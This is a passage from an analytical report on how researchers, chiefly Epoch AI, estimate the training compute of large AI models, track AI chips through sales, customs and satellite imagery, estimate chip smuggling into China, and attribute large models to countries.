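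This uncertainty helps explain why 22 models are doubtful. They include models whose confidence interval overlaps the threshold, and others for which Epoch AI had no estimate but suspected a large training run because of the model's ranking and the developer's resources. With the spread calculated above, the 90% interval for a single benchmark estimate extends about a factor of five each way, so any estimate between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 leaves some doubt about which side of 10^25 the model is on. Epoch AI doesn't give the probability that each doubtful model is above the threshold. As an illustration, if all 22 had the same chance as the model in the example, between 25% and 40%, five to nine of them would be above it.

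The true number of models above 10^25 FLOP could also be lower than the 33 listed. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, is listed at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate based on its benchmark scores. On the same assumptions, there is nearly a one in three chance that it used less than 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because the curves would wrongly attribute to training any gains from extra compute used while answering. Epoch listed both models as speculative because OpenAI had probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough hardware for a large run. Extended reasoning has since become normal in leading models, so the method no longer works well for them. Their developers also disclose the least, and the other methods require more disclosure than this one.

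Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 did better than Movie Gen in user preference tests, and both developers had ample hardware, so Epoch added the two models to its list of those believed to exceed 10^25 FLOP. This method supports a guess about whether a model passed that threshold, but not an estimate of how much compute it used.

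Some compute estimates in the database are derived from benchmark scores, so using them to show that compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular. Epoch AI records the method behind each figure so that researchers can filter these entries out.

### What the search misses

Companies sometimes release a product without disclosing the model behind it. When Rahman and colleagues looked at commercial services in 2024, they could not tell whether Microsoft's Azure chatbots used Microsoft's own models or GPT-4. ByteDance's Tako chatbot almost certainly did not use GPT-4, but there was no public information about the size of its model. YouChat and the writing service Rytr relied on OpenAI's models, so they added nothing to the count. Cybersecurity companies such as Darktrace and McAfee also reveal little about their systems. Counting products would therefore count some models twice, but ignoring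 them could miss large models.

Models that a developer never announces are even harder to find. A company may train a large model for internal use, as a teacher for a smaller one, or as an experiment that it later abandons. Such a model won't appear in leaderboards, repositories or news searches. Rahman and colleagues suggested that identifying which organisations could do such training would help, but did not attempt it. Estimates of how many chips each company has could put an upper bound on its hidden training, though companies also use their chips to run models for users.

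Most estimates cover only a model's final training run, which can be a small part of the compute used to develop it. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's overall development, including experiments. A tracker that counted only final runs would therefore show OpenAI's compute use falling when the total was probably rising.

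### Less disclosure and fewer estimates

All of these methods need some information from developers, who have been publishing less of it. In the AI Index's chart of access to training code, 80 of the 95 notable models from 2025 were released without that code. The AI Index also reports that several of the most resource-intensive models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were released without parameter counts, data sizes or training times. As Stanford HAI points out, outsiders can still estimate compute that developers don't report. But without those three figures, they have to use less accurate methods based on benchmark scores or remarks about cost.

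*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 items of information about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, partly because the index changed. Only nine items stayed the same, several others became stricter, and some companies were scored for the first time. Individual cases are better evidence of a decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed a training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

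Only IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute for their final training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine compute items. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models Epoch AI believes used the most compute reveal the least about it. These developers could disclose much more, as IBM did when it put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which the final pre-training run accounted for only $2 million.

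Open-weight developers are not reliably better at reporting compute. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation for 41 open releases from 17 model families against 24 items from the transparency index. Only two releases fully met the requirement for reporting the compute of the final run. From one release to the next within a family, the documentation stopped meeting a compute item in ten cases and began meeting one in six. OLMo, a family of fully open models, met the final-run requirement for OLMo 2 but not for OLMo 3.

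Outsiders may still be able to estimate a model's training compute when its developer misses that requirement. Some developers in the audit gave chip-hours but too little detail to earn the point, and 37 of the 41 releases disclosed the size of their training data. For an open-weight model, anyone can also count the parameters from the files.

That explains a contrast in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed ones did not, including every closed system from 2026. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis and does not claim to cover every release. He also took most compute figures from Epoch AI and a series derived from its data, so the audit mainly confirms which systems lack an Epoch AI estimate. Still, the missing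 estimates would help explain why Grok 4 remained the largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026.

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that, according to Nvidia's chief executive, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Even if each chip were no faster than an A100, 100,000 of them running at 30% utilisation would pass 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Blackwell chips are several times faster, so Astra very probably exceeded that level. The article doesn't give the training time, so it is unclear by how much. A six-month run would use six times as much compute as a one-month run on the same chips.

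## How chips and data centres are tracked across borders

Even when a developer keeps a model's size secret, the chips used to train it leave evidence. Chip companies report revenue to investors, customs offices record shipments, and a building full of AI chips needs cooling equipment large enough to see in satellite images. Analysts use this evidence to estimate how much computing capacity exists and to decide which country to count it under.

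A chip can be assigned to different countries depending on whether it is classified by owner, location or user. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology, includes a ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. If Oracle owns those chips and ByteDance rents them, the owner is American, the location is Malaysia and the user is Chinese.

| Evidence | Main sources | What it measures |
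|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | company accounts, analysts' estimates | chips delivered worldwide |
| Chip ownership | sales figures, divided among buyers | which companies own the chips |
| Chip imports | customs records | which countries the chips entered |
| Data centres | satellite images, permits, company statements | capacity at a particular site |

None of the four directly measures who uses the chips.

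### Sales and ownership

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold from company accounts. For example, AMD, an American rival of Nvidia, said that its MI300 line of AI chips brought in more than $1 billion in the second quarter of 2024. The main model, the MI300X, cost roughly $10,000 to $15,000. If all of that $1 billion had come from the MI300X, AMD would have sold between 67,000 and 100,000 of them. But AMD sold a mix of models and rarely reports AI chip revenue separately. Epoch AI therefore gives each unknown a range, draws values from those ranges many times, and reports the spread of the results. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90% intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two, and Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

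Amazon mostly rents out its Trainium chips instead of selling them. You et al. started with an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two data centres and assumed these were about half the total. The "sales" figure for Amazon therefore can't be used to check the data-centre figures independently.

For Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, who disagree. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 Ascend 910B chips and 653,000 of the newer 910C for 2025, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. Epoch AI settled on about 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C.

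Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. A 910C counts for a little under 0.8 of an H100 and a 910B for about a third. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 total at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's numbers convert to only about 390,000, which is below that range, so the interval depends heavily on Epoch AI's decision to trust SemiAnalysis.

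Converting chips to H100-equivalents compares only their arithmetic speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American export controls, and ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s as 224,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk also says the H20's memory arguably makes it better than an H100 for answering users. H100-equivalents are therefore a better guide to training capacity than to capacity for running finished models.

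Sales figures also include chips that nobody has installed yet. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest quarter accounts for roughly a fifth of everything sold so far, and some of those chips will not yet have a data centre to go into.

The ownership data divide these sales among buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) bases this division on financial disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own data-centre research. It treats all mainland Chinese customers as one group, and leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI gets most of its computing capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic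 from Google and Amazon, so a ranking of chip owners would miss two of the most important developers.

Counting computing power by user rather than by location can change a country's total a great deal. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 1.8 million in China and 1.0 million abroad. The estimate for capacity abroad is the least certain, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity served Chinese companies, and none would say.

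### Customs records

Customs records are better evidence of a chip's location than ownership data. In October 2026 Epoch AI opened a database that combines customs records with domestic production figures to estimate where AI chips end up. A server that an American company installs in Malaysia counts as Malaysian in this database and as American in the ownership data. Such differences are one reason why Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of AI compute since 2022 at about 10%, while its share in the ownership data was just over 5% at the end of 2025.

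Customs records use product categories much broader than "AI chip". Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. Ordinary computers are unlikely to explain such a large increase, but the records don't show how much of it was AI hardware or who would use that hardware.

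Looking only at the category for chips would also miss many of them. In 2023 the United States reported importing $40 billion of chips, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Those imports and domestic production together account for only about half of American consumption. Much of the rest presumably arrives inside finished goods, including servers. UN trade data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong on its way to the mainland can appear in the export totals twice.

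### Measuring a data centre from above

Satellite images can show where chips are running after they have cleared customs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Cooling is the most useful of these for estimating size, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, estimates the capacity of each from its type and the number and size of its fans, and calculates:

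IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the servers and network equipment. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The number of chips is IT power divided by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of server and network power.

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure, but Epoch AI tuned its model partly on such reference cases, so the match is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems. Epoch AI believes that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled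 condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. The method also fails for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

By late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 data centres, mostly in the United States. On 6 November, Epoch AI estimated that the database included 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 78%. Coverage is better in the United States partly because many local governments there put building and air-quality permits online. Federal Reserve staff who used the data (2026) told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, since they include only verified systems.

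Outsiders can check some of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* contrasts Epoch AI's public method with that of SemiAnalysis, which sells its model to companies. But the paper adds that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the satellite images.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei owns the chips at its data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China with cheap electricity and a cool climate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that the site has 170 MW of IT power and computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

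Epoch AI first identified which buildings were running. It excluded the northern part of the site, where the cooling equipment was too limited for AI chips. Elsewhere, it looked for finished buildings with turning fans, which leave coloured streaks in satellite images. Building 4 was nearly complete in February 2025, but in March 2026 it still had a crane above it and no visible vapour over its cooling towers. Epoch AI counted it as operational only in May 2026, when the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Counting buildings once their exteriors looked finished would have included Building 4's chips more than a year too early.

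By August 2026 three buildings were operational. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish technology site's account of Epoch AI's research, gives a capacity of 286 MW for these three and a fourth that was nearly ready. Epoch AI then allowed for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the wider Horinger New Area:

286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

Epoch AI's total for the four buildings is 216 MW. Subtracting 46 MW for the fourth, which it expected to open in December, leaves 170 MW.

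To work out which chips that power was running, Epoch AI used its estimates of Huawei's sales and allowed for a delay between sale and installation. This gave about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B. With a 910C at 0.76 of an H100 and a 910B at 0.34:

105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.34 ≈ 82,500 H100-equivalents

That is within 2% of Epoch AI's figure, and rounding could explain the gap.

Xataka reports that the substation can supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW. Both figures support the estimate that the buildings could draw 286 MW, but neither shows how many racks are full. The 76% figure is an average for a district where the authorities count 62 data-centre projects, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). The same method would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents if Huawei's racks were all full, and about 53,000 if they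 were half full.

The district authorities claim 146,000 petaflops of AI computing for the whole area (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site alone has 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. Because the site is part of the district, the two figures can't both be right if they use the same number format and date. In 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at about half the speed, the site would have some 80,000 petaflops, a little over half the district's total. That is plausible, but ABC Color doesn't report the number format or whether the official figure includes the building that opened in August.

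### What the site could train

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If one training run used the whole site at 35% utilisation, its speed would be:

81,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.35 ≈ 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The run would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day. It would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about four days and 10^26 in about 41. It would take nearly seven months to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for Grok 4. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2, an American site with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could reach 10^26 in three days.

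If Epoch AI's power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4, training could take anywhere from 29 to 57 days instead of 41. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve the time. But the calculation optimistically assumes that Huawei's chips work together as well as Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. At 15% utilisation, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 95 days. The calculation also assumes that a single run can use all three buildings, but they are in two separate zones and may not share a fast enough network.

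When checking a developer's report, a cluster's capacity gives only an upper limit on how much training could have been done there. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia to run its models for users, and currently has no plans to train on them. From above, such a site would look much like a training centre. Chips can also sit idle. ABC Color cites an estimate by Tencent, a Chinese technology company, that average use of the AI chips in China's computing centres was below 30%.

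### When trade records disagree

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips that reach China anyway are missing from the sales figures for Chinese customers, but they sometimes appear in trade records.

Each shipment between two countries should appear twice, as an export in one country's records and as an import in the other's. Epoch AI compared the two sets of records for servers sent from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

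Freight and insurance, which import values often include, could not explain a sixfold difference between the figures. A more serious alternative explanation is that the countries classify the same trade differently. If Malaysia sends a server to Hong Kong and a trader there sends it on to China, China may record Malaysia as the origin while Malaysia records Hong Kong as the destination. Some of the servers may also not have contained restricted chips. Investigators can use the mismatch to decide where to look, but it can't establish what was in any particular shipment.

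Individual cases make the suspicion more credible. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers in June and 30 AI servers worth about $12.2 million in October 2026, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). At the October price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent nearly 8,000 servers. On 30 November the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its buyers there. The manufacturers evidently had information about chips in Malaysia that the government lacked.

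### Estimating how many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China and excludes Chinese companies' use of cloud services abroad, which American rules generally permit.

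One half of Epoch AI's model starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Court cases and investigative reporting describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing, and two cases account for nearly 90% of them. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, though the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million of it reached China. The other is based on Bloomberg's reporting about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could locate about 86,000. These are allegations, and the model includes the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China.

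Epoch AI reduces the total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling has been detected, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A 10% detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate, so the result depends heavily on this assumption. This half of the model gives a median of 530,000.

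The other half estimates the size of the market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each sells. The inputs for 2024 are 38 to 150 sellers, a range based on press investigations, and about 200 to 12,000 chips a year per seller. After an adjustment for sales that bypass this market, the median estimate is 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, with more weight on the first. The combined interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than either original interval. It is probably too narrow, because both estimates draw on some of the same cases and news reports, so their errors are not independent.

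ChinaTalk's separate estimate is 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its agreement with Epoch AI's estimate is only partly reassuring, because both build on an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A single discovery can also change such figures substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

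Direct documentary evidence covers far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, in trade data from 2023 to 2025. It counted only chips that the records named, and says these figures are almost certainly too low.

The Malaysian trade gap is a more useful comparison, because Epoch AI published it five months after the smuggling estimate and drew it from different records. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is below Epoch AI's range, but the gap covers only one route into China. If most of the gap is smuggled AI hardware, a total of several hundred thousand is easy to believe, while 1.6 million would require much larger flows through other routes.

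## Which countries host the largest developers

A country can have many AI chips but no large developer, or a large developer that rents many of its chips abroad. Identifying which countries host the largest developers therefore requires a country attribution rule, which assigns each model to one or more countries. On Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Britain ranks second under one reasonable rule and has no models under another.

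### Assigning a model to a country

The simplest rule assigns a model to the country where its developer has its headquarters, even if the developer has staff and buildings elsewhere. Epoch AI's country page uses this rule but puts models built jointly by developers from different countries in a separate "Multinational" class. The documentation for Epoch AI's model database uses the same word for a single organisation with ties to several countries, so a model that Google DeepMind built alone is multinational by the documentation's definition but not by the country page's.

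Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, uses Epoch AI's data in *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2025). A model can count for every country where its authors' institutions are located, so the country totals can add up to more than the number of models. For example, a model with fifty authors working in California and one in Zurich would count once for the United States and once for Switzerland.

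A count could also use the country where the training chips ran. This would suit a government that wants to question the company operating the machines. But Epoch AI's model database has no field for training location, and outsiders often can't find it out.

Google DeepMind is the hardest developer to assign to a country under most of these rules. DeepMind started in London, Google bought it in 2014, and in April 2023 it merged with Google Brain, an American team. Rahman and colleagues counted its models as British before the merger and multinational afterwards. Epoch AI's data on model capabilities list both the United States and the United Kingdom. If developers are assigned by headquarters, the country depends on whether one uses DeepMind's offices in London or its parent company's in California.

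Falcon-180B belongs to the United Arab Emirates if models are assigned by headquarters, since its developer, TII, is in Abu Dhabi. If they are assigned by where they were trained, it belongs to the country that housed the Amazon machines TII rented. Amazon is American but runs data centres in many countries, so its nationality doesn't show which country that was.

ByteDance raises the same problem in reverse. If it trained a model on the cluster in Johor that it is thought to rent from Oracle, the model would count as Chinese by its developer's headquarters and Malaysian by where it was trained. This could affect more than a few models, since ChinaTalk estimates that over a third of the computing capacity available to Chinese users is outside China, though nobody has published how much of that capacity they use for training.

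The table applies several of these rules to the 33 models that Epoch AI listed above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. Six come from Google DeepMind: four Gemini models and two video models, Veo 2 and Veo 3.

| Country | DeepMind counts as American | DeepMind counts as British | DeepMind counts as multinational | DeepMind counts for both countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 20 | 20 | 26 |
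| United Kingdom | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Multinational | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| China | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| France | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 33 | 33 | 39 |

The United States leads by a wide margin in every column. Britain's position depends entirely on one company.

The earliest count, by Rahman and colleagues, had found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP by April 2024. Of these, 43 were American, 19 Chinese, 6 British, 10 from other single countries and 3 multinational. DeepMind had developed all six of the British models and two of the multinational ones. Counting DeepMind as American would raise the US total from 43 to 51 and leave Britain with none.

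### Models above 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI's country page has a more recent count at this threshold, but its text and the table behind its chart give very different numbers. According to the text, the United States has over half of all known large-scale models and China has a quarter, while the European Union has 45 models and the United Kingdom has 42. The table's rows for September 2025, the last month covered, are China 169, United States 320, Multinational 383, Other 444 and United Kingdom 453.

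Britain plainly hasn't produced 453 large-scale models, over a hundred more than the United States. The numbers do make sense as the edges of a stacked chart, in which each line includes everything beneath it. Subtracting each row from the next gives:

- China: 169
- United States: 320 − 169 = 151
- Multinational: 383 − 320 = 63
- Other single countries: 444 − 383 = 61
- United Kingdom: 453 − 444 = 9

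Two facts support this reading. The "United Kingdom" line rises by about one with each new model in the table, as a running total of all models would. The same subtraction for early April 2024 gives Britain six models, the number Rahman and colleagues reported at the time.

If the subtraction is right, the text is wrong about the shares. China would have 37% of the 453 models and the United States 33%. Even if every multinational model counted as American, the US share would be only 47% (214 models). The sentence about "over half" and "a quarter" appears almost word for word in the April 2024 report, when it was true (53% and 23%). Epoch AI seems to have updated the European counts and left the rest of the wording unchanged.

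The United States may still be ahead of China, because China's lead in the subtracted figures is only 18 models and the multinational class holds 63. Britain has 42 models in the text but only 9 in the chart, so about 33 British-linked models are probably in the multinational class, and many of these must be Google DeepMind's. If all 33 counted as American, the United States would lead by 184 to 169.

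Disclosure also affects the count, because the chart only includes models for which Epoch AI has a compute figure. Chinese companies publish the parameters of many of their large models, which makes an estimate possible. For example, Epoch AI's capability data include compute figures for Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, but not for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro, which are all very likely above 10^23 FLOP. Across the whole database, 98% of entries list a country, but only 38% have a training compute figure.

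An incomplete search can push the count the other way. The chart now shows about 65 Chinese and 65 American models for early April 2024, whereas Rahman and colleagues had found 19 and 43 by then. Epoch AI has evidently added many older models since. The first dataset made the American lead look larger than it was, which fits with how many unfamiliar models the team found on Baidu.

The evidence suggests that the two countries have been roughly level at 10^23 FLOP for some time. By the same subtraction, they had about 50 models each at the end of 2023 and almost 110 each at the end of 2024. Ranking them would require a recount from the model-by-model data, with a stated rule for counting Google DeepMind.

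The list of other countries has changed much less. Rahman and colleagues found large-scale models from 18 countries in April 2024. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), with data updated in August 2026, covers 20 places, listing Hong Kong separately from China. Five are members of the European Union: Bulgaria, Finland, France, Germany and Poland. No country in Africa or Latin America appears, and neither does India, although the original search included Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The number of large-scale models has grown several times over, but nearly all the growth has come from countries that already had one.

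### Models above 10^25 FLOP

The American lead is much clearer at the EU's threshold. American developers account for 26 of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list, when developers are classified by headquarters and Google DeepMind is counted under its parent company. OpenAI has eight, Google DeepMind six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI and Inflection have two each, and Nvidia has one.

The four Chinese models are ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra, and GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus from Zhipu AI, now also called Z.ai. The French company Mistral AI has two models, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has one.

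Epoch AI's 22 doubtful models could change these totals. They include the video generators Kling and Seedance, both from Chinese companies. Even if all 22 were Chinese and above the threshold, China would only match the United States' total of 26. The totals could also be too high. GLM-4-Plus is listed at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently estimated from its benchmark scores. If that method overestimated the figure by as much as its largest error in testing, which was for DeepSeek-V2, the true figure would be about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

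Later data add at least three models to the list. By December 2025, Epoch AI had estimates, all marked speculative, of 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Adding these gives 28 American models, 5 Chinese, 2 French and 1 Saudi. These counts are minimums because they leave out models with no compute estimate, including most recent closed American models.

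All the models known or thought to exceed 10^26 FLOP are American. Epoch AI has lowered its estimate of Grok-3's training compute from 4.6 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and its capability data include no figure for Claude Opus 4, which its earlier list had put at 1.5 × 10^26. GPT-6 Astra very probably exceeds 10^26 FLOP too. The Chinese model Kimi K3 is large enough to be worth checking, but it would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, roughly ten times as many as its predecessor used.

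### Counting compute instead of models

In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute of the models Epoch AI lists as notable, based on data to August 2026. He adds up the models' training compute for each year and calculates each country's share, dividing a model's compute equally if it has ties to several countries. A plain count of models would instead give one just above the threshold as much weight as one forty times larger.

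Applying this method to the mid-2025 list shows how much difference the weighting makes. Of the 33 models, 25 have a numerical estimate, and together they used about 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP:

| Country | Share of the 33 models | Share of compute (25 models) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 79% | 90% |
| China | 12% | 7% |
| France | 6% | 3% |
| Saudi Arabia | 3% | 1% |

Google DeepMind counts as American here. Splitting its compute between the United States and Britain, as Poleg would, moves about 3% of the total to Britain. Grok-3 alone makes up 37% of the compute, so the national shares depend heavily on the estimate for that one model. Without Grok-3, the American share would be 84% and the Chinese share 11%.

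This approach leaves out models without a compute estimate, which is a serious gap among the largest models. The eight it omits all come from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Including them would probably raise the American share further, or Britain's if DeepMind counts as British.

AI hardware appears to be similarly concentrated. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined.

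Counts of notable models suggest a smaller gap. *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024* (Bett, 2025), an infographic in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, lists 40 for the United States, 15 for China and 3 for France. These figures appear to come from Stanford's AI Index. The accompanying text also gives France only one, so the French figure is unreliable. Small models can also count as notable if they are influential.

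| Measure | Date | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^23 FLOP, first count | April 2024 | 43 | 19 | 2.3 |
| Models above 10^23 FLOP, from the later chart | September 2025 | about 151 | about 169 | 0.9 |
| Notable models | released in 2024 | 40 | 15 | 2.7 |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | mid-2025 | 26 | 4 | 6.5 |
| AI compute by location | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 |

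The ratio is highest for the measures that reflect very large amounts of compute. This makes sense if hardware limits Chinese developers. Many Chinese companies and universities can afford a training run just above 10^23 FLOP, but much larger runs need chips that US export controls have made scarce in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Money also matters, and Epoch AI estimates that the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies is about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

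The difference in capability is smaller than the difference in compute. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, Chinese models released since 2023 have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, seven months of growth multiplies it by:

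5^(7/12) ≈ 2.6

But Grok 4's estimated training compute is 33 times Qwen3-Max's, partly because Grok 4 is an outlier. It scored 147 on the index, below GPT-5's 150, despite using more than seven times as much compute. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison for Qwen3-Max, which scored 145, and its estimate is 4.4 times Qwen3-Max's. Kimi K2 Thinking also scored 145, with less than a third of Qwen3-Max's estimated compute. Three of these four estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 30, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but they do suggest that some Chinese developers get more capability from each operation.

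Epoch AI also writes that every model at the frontier of capability since 2023 came from the United States. That depends on how one counts Google DeepMind. Its Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, above GPT-5.1's 150 and the 152 that GPT-5.2 reached a month later. The same dataset lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

### The main developers outside the United States

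The next table covers the best-documented developers outside the United States, except Google DeepMind. It lists each developer's model with the highest training compute in Epoch AI's lists or in the calculations above. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and A.X K1 come from the developers' own parameter and token counts.

| Developer | Headquarters | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
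| Zhipu AI | China | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10^24 |
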